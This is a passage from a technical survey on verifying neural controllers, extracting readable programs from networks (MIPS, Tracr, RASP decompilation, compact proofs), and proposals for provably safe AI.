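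*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) sets the error range more rigorously by using conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a range that a new error exceeds with at most a chosen probability. The method then computes the reachable states over a limited time and adds a statistical bound for starting states it has not sampled. This gives a sound probability of safety over that time, which is weaker than REVEL's worst-case guarantee but does not require a hand-written model.

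### Proving the shield once, with unknown parameters

Redoing the proof whenever the model changes takes a lot of computation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by proving a shield safe for a whole family of models. An expert writes the equations with unknown quantities, and the shield uses upper and lower bounds on those quantities. As measurements arrive, the bounds tighten and the shield allows more actions, while the same proof still applies.

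One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point but whose braking strength is unknown. A train travelling at speed v with guaranteed braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, it needs 400 metres if the guaranteed braking is only 0.5 metres per second squared. Once measurements raise that guarantee to 0.8 metres per second squared, the shield can let the train come within 250 metres of the point before braking.

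Because the measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The system starts with a limit on the total probability of error, such as one in a million, and every update uses up part of it. When too little remains, the shield skips the update and keeps its old bounds. The learning agent can choose how much of the limit each update uses and how to weight the measurements, but it must choose before observing their values. Otherwise it could select the measurements that make the brakes look strongest. The guarantee still depends on the expert's equations and the assumed noise distribution.

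### Training and verifying a single policy

REVEL's network still needs its shield after training. *VESPA* avoids this by alternating training and verification on the decision tree that will control the system, so there is no network to shield. On cart-pole, two rounds of training on counterexamples extended the proofs as far as ten rounds of ordinary training did. However, during training *VESPA* runs trees that may be unsafe, which is acceptable in a simulator but might not be on a real machine.

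*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* verifies the neural controller itself during training, which REVEL's designers had considered infeasible. It begins with a short time horizon and lengthens it as the controller improves. Each gradient step changes the network only slightly, so the verifier can reuse earlier results. The proofs hold only for a limited time and for a neural model of the environment, but they apply directly to the deployed network.

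## Recovering programs from a network's internal computation

Most of the extraction methods described so far fit a tree or program to a record of the network's actions. Exact conversion into a tree uses the network's weights, but the tree is often too large to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, examine the weights and activations (the values the network's units take as it runs) and try to write down the algorithm they find.

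A program that follows the network's own algorithm should be more likely to agree with it on untested inputs. In most of this work, though, tests are the only evidence that the program and network agree. Many of the networks process lists of symbols instead of controlling a system, but the question of equivalence is the same.

### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present a method called MIPS for recurrent networks. Such a network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that serves as its memory:

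```
hidden = f(hidden, input)
output = g(hidden)
```

Here f and g are small networks. MIPS turns them into Python as follows:

1. Search for the smallest network that is right on a whole batch of 65,536 test samples.
2. Simplify the weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state to get simpler ones, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
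3. Record the hidden states and look for clusters that can stand for bits or whole numbers. States at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, lie on a grid with spacing 1.5, so MIPS labels them 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Write f and g as lookup tables over these labels, and search for a simple formula that reproduces each table.

When the task was to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which is enough for two bits. With clearer variable names, the resulting program is

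```
carry = 0
for each pair of bits c, d, lowest first:
    output = carry XOR c XOR d
    carry  = (carry + c + d > 1)
```

This is column addition as taught in school.

Reading a network's mechanism can reveal computation that a copy of its behaviour would leave out. In one task, the network had to output 1 when two input bits were both 1. A program fitted to the outputs would need only "c and d". The MIPS program also keeps a bit that depends on earlier inputs and updates it by a rule with six cases, but the bit never affects the output. The network presumably kept the same useless memory, which no test of its outputs could have revealed.

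The networks had learned all 62 tasks to perfect test accuracy, and MIPS solved 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS failed when noise in the hidden states put wrong entries in the lookup tables, and when a network stored continuous quantities, as in finding the most common number in a list. Larger memories are also a problem because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit strings, and there are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

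A task counted as solved if the program was right on all the test data, so MIPS does not prove that the program and the network are equivalent. For the binary adder, Michaud and colleagues also translated the Python program into Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and proved that the translation adds correctly. The theorem covers only ten-bit numbers, although they write that the result covers any binary numbers, and it applies to the translated program, not the network. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so running the network on all of them would have shown whether it also adds correctly at that length.

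### Programs compiled into transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of symbols called tokens. Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and small networks called MLPs then compute at each position separately. The programming language RASP has operations that correspond to both parts. For attention, "select" chooses which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" combines the values there. Other operations work on one position at a time, as MLPs do.

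Lindner and colleagues built *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the compiler encodes selections as attention matrices and any function with finitely many inputs as a lookup table. It approximates continuous functions to a required accuracy.

Training a network to imitate a program gives no bound on the error between samples, which is the main weakness of imitation. Compiling the program into a network avoids this. If the program uses only lookup tables and selections, a correct compiler produces a network with the same outputs, apart from rounding, so a proof about the program's outputs also applies to the network. Where the compiler approximates a function, the proof needs a margin for the approximation error.

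Compiled transformers, however, often have more layers than they need and much wider internal vectors than trained ones, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Researchers mainly use them as test cases, because the right explanation is known in advance. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) also uses them as training data for a model that translates weights back into RASP. Success on compiled weights would not show that such a model can translate the weights of ordinary networks.

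### Transformers designed for conversion

Another approach is to train a transformer that can only learn what can be converted into a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen do this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Their networks store information in separate named variables, and each attention head reads particular variables by a fixed matching rule. During training, a head can use a mixture of several variables, but these mixtures gradually sharpen into single choices. A fixed procedure then translates the network into Python.

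The program corresponds to the sharpened network, which can behave very differently from the soft one. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) measured both partway through training on an addition task. The soft network got 90.5% of sums completely right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%.

They also found a fault that sampling had missed. The task was to replace each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs, and the program was right on its entire test set. They then used the Z3 solver to search for a failure, and it found seven copies of the symbol 4. The program returned six at every position. Its code showed why:

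```
same  = positions that hold the same symbol
count = number of positions in same
answer = the label with the highest score, from 1 to 6
```

The program counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example required one. For a second network of the same design, Lee and colleagues tried every list of one to seven symbols from a six-symbol alphabet, 335,922 in all, and found 42 failures. A uniform random sample of a thousand of these lists would include none of those 42 about 88% of the time.

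Five new networks, trained with additional examples that had larger counts, were all right on every list. This proves by exhaustion that the networks themselves are correct on those lists, but the proof does not cover lists of eight symbols.

Readable code did not always make the program's behaviour clear. One program for ranking symbols by frequency counted correctly but still gave a wrong answer. Its final step multiplies each count by learned weights, and the correct count of one symbol lowered the right answer's score by 8.6 but a wrong answer's score by only 1.4. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors like this one but did not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

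*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines a convertible transformer with the formula search of MIPS. Each attention head learns to fetch a single value, and each small MLP combines two values. The extraction gives a head a label such as "read the item three places back" if the head behaves that way on a large enough fraction of validation inputs. The final program therefore approximates the network, and Zhang and colleagues do not prove the two equivalent. The method solved about as many of the shared tasks as MIPS did.

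### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with transformers that were not designed to be converted into programs. Their method first translates the network into a version of RASP, with a variable for each path that information can take through the network. They prove that this program has the same outputs as the network if layer normalisation, which rescales the activations according to their spread, acts as a fixed linear operation. In practice, this condition holds only approximately.

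The exact program is usually unreadable because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string translates into 56 lines, and a four-layer transformer for the same task translates into 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues then prune every part whose removal hardly changes the output, which leaves three lines in both cases.

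After pruning, a program is no longer guaranteed to be equivalent to the network, because it only has to match the network's predictions on 90% of sampled inputs to be accepted.

One recovered program decides which symbol may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep:

```
shares = average of the tokens so far
allow "("  if shares["("] - shares[")"] < 4*shares[start]
allow ")"  if shares["("] > shares[")"]
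allow end  if shares["("] = shares[")"]
```

Attention produces averages, which cannot directly measure depth. But the start marker occurs once in every string, so comparing the other tokens' shares with the marker's share recovers their counts. The last three lines are the researchers' interpretation of a learned function, based on its behaviour on sample inputs. That function is still a small neural network in the program itself.

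Decompilation worked only for transformers that handled longer inputs than those in training. Among these transformers, it succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for the six other tasks and languages, where the transformers could not handle longer inputs. The networks had at most four layers. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be converted into a simple RASP program, although parts of one might be.

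*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) looks for such parts by using one language model to write Python programs that reproduce the attention patterns of another. In tests, some of these programs could replace the original attention heads without substantially changing the model's behaviour.

Language models can also decompile a network by reading its weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a network that plays the video game Breakout. Without running the network, each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had written this network itself, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero, so the models were recovering a program already written into the weights.

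Networks trained in the usual way were harder. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player hits a mole by standing beside it and choosing "do nothing". Astra located the nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 guessed when the weights held no structure it recognised. When asked what language each of three small text models had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one had trained on English.

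Proofs of agreement exist for circuits, which are simpler objects than programs. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour when the remaining units stay at constant values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same input to a network and its circuit and use a verifier to bound the difference between the outputs. The bound holds at every point in small regions around chosen images, whereas circuits found by sampling can stop matching the network after tiny changes to an image. If such regions covered a policy's whole inductive invariant, the bound would be the uniform error that a margin proof requires. However, they tested standard image networks, and a circuit is still a network rather than a readable program.

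### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use what they know about a network's mechanism to shorten a proof about the network itself, rather than replacing the network with a program.

Their transformers read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 trained networks.

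A shorter proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. For the input 5, 9, 2, 7, the proof uses simpler inputs that contain the maximum 9, the final number 7 and at most one other number, such as 9, 5, 5, 7. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. If it is wrong on any of them, the proof counts the original as wrong too, which keeps the bound valid but lowers it.

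Still shorter proofs consider parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each. This can be very pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes y and another −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minimums add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking minimums. The approximate cost and the average result of four kinds of proof were:

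| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, with averages moved | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without this step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation gives a weak bound, so the method also tests explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied it to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had proposed two rival explanations of these networks, but neither yielded a useful bound. Using their own explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. For the other networks,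 either the explanation is incomplete or the proof's estimates are too loose.

An accuracy bound is weaker than a safety proof. A bound of 95.3% allows wrong outputs on up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The method can use any formally defined property, but a property that must hold for every input needs a bound of exactly 100%.

Gross and colleagues identify small unexplained errors as the main obstacle to extending their proofs to larger networks. If we don't know how these errors combine, a proof has to cover the worst case at every step. If each layer can add an error of 0.01 and double the error it receives, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

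*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate compact proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that expresses the activations of many layers as combinations of shared features. Earlier compact proofs had to be written by hand for each network. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bounds are informative for individual MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model.

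### Extraction as a route to provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people could safely use AI systems far too complex for them to understand. With program extraction included, the proposal is:

1. A capable network learns a task.
2. An AI system extracts what the network learned as a program.
3. People state formally what the program must and must not do.
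4. They supply a model of the world in which the program will act.
5. An AI system finds a proof that the program meets the specification in that model.
6. A simple checker confirms the proof, and the program runs in place of the network.

The proposal requires little trust in the AI systems that do the work, because the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long, rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. As with VIPER's trees, the extracted program does not have to be faithful to the network. People do have to trust the specification, the world model and the checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the same three components, but its definition covers AI systems in general and does not depend on extraction.

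So far, the evidence that networks can be turned into programs comes from small networks and single attention heads. One objection to extending it to more capable networks is that much of what they have learned may not fit into short code. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to any images. The resulting networks averaged 50% accuracy. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of every digit reached 82%, and a trained network reached 97%.

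This experiment shows that Astra could not write a good classifier from general knowledge, but a short program might still exist. Still, even the simple method needs ten average images of 784 pixels each, or 7,840 numbers that come from data, and the trained network has about 26,500 weights. A language model has to store far more about the world, and writing its weights out as Python would not make them easier to reason about.

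One reply is to leave such knowledge in the network and verify only the code that decides what the network's output may do, such as a shield. But this weakens the case for extraction, because a shield works even if no one can read the network. A shield also needs a rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and for advice or persuasion that rule may be as hard to write as the program.

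Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects objections to verifying advanced AI, including that nobody has a complete physical model linking an agent's actions to their results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the model can be incomplete if it has enough detail for the particular specification, and that it should include too many outcomes rather than too few where possible.

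This reply is convincing for some properties, such as a program never sending a file outside a company's network. Proving that requires a model of the computer and its connections, but not of the people who use it. Proving that a program's advice never leads to serious harm requires a model of how people respond. If the model allows every possible response, almost any advice could end badly, and no useful program would pass.

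Yampolskiy's sources also object that verification is undecidable in general and that every new version of a system needs a new proof. Undecidability rules out a method that can verify all programs, but engineers need only one program that performs the task and has a proof. They can reject any candidate they can't verify, as the synthesis methods with barrier certificates do.

Repeating proofs is taking less human effort as AI systems get better at writing them. Michaud and colleagues needed more than a hundred lines of hand-annotated Dafny to verify an adder of about ten lines. Two years later, in Cao and colleagues' work on control systems, a language model wrote machine-checked proofs. Such tools make it more practical to prove a property again after each update, so a proof no longer has to remain valid after the transfer from one policy to another.

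In both of those examples, the specification was already available. Dafny has ten-bit addition built in, and each control system came with its set of unsafe states. Deciding what to prove is harder for goals such as "answer the patient's question well" or "do not manipulate the user", which have no comparable definition.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proving properties that are easy to specify would already bring large gains in areas such as cybersecurity. A proof that a program cannot read another user's files is valuable even if nobody can define good advice. An AI system could also draft specifications for harder tasks, but a proof checker cannot check whether a draft matches what people want. If a delivery robot's specification only forbids hitting people, a robot that never leaves the warehouse satisfies it.
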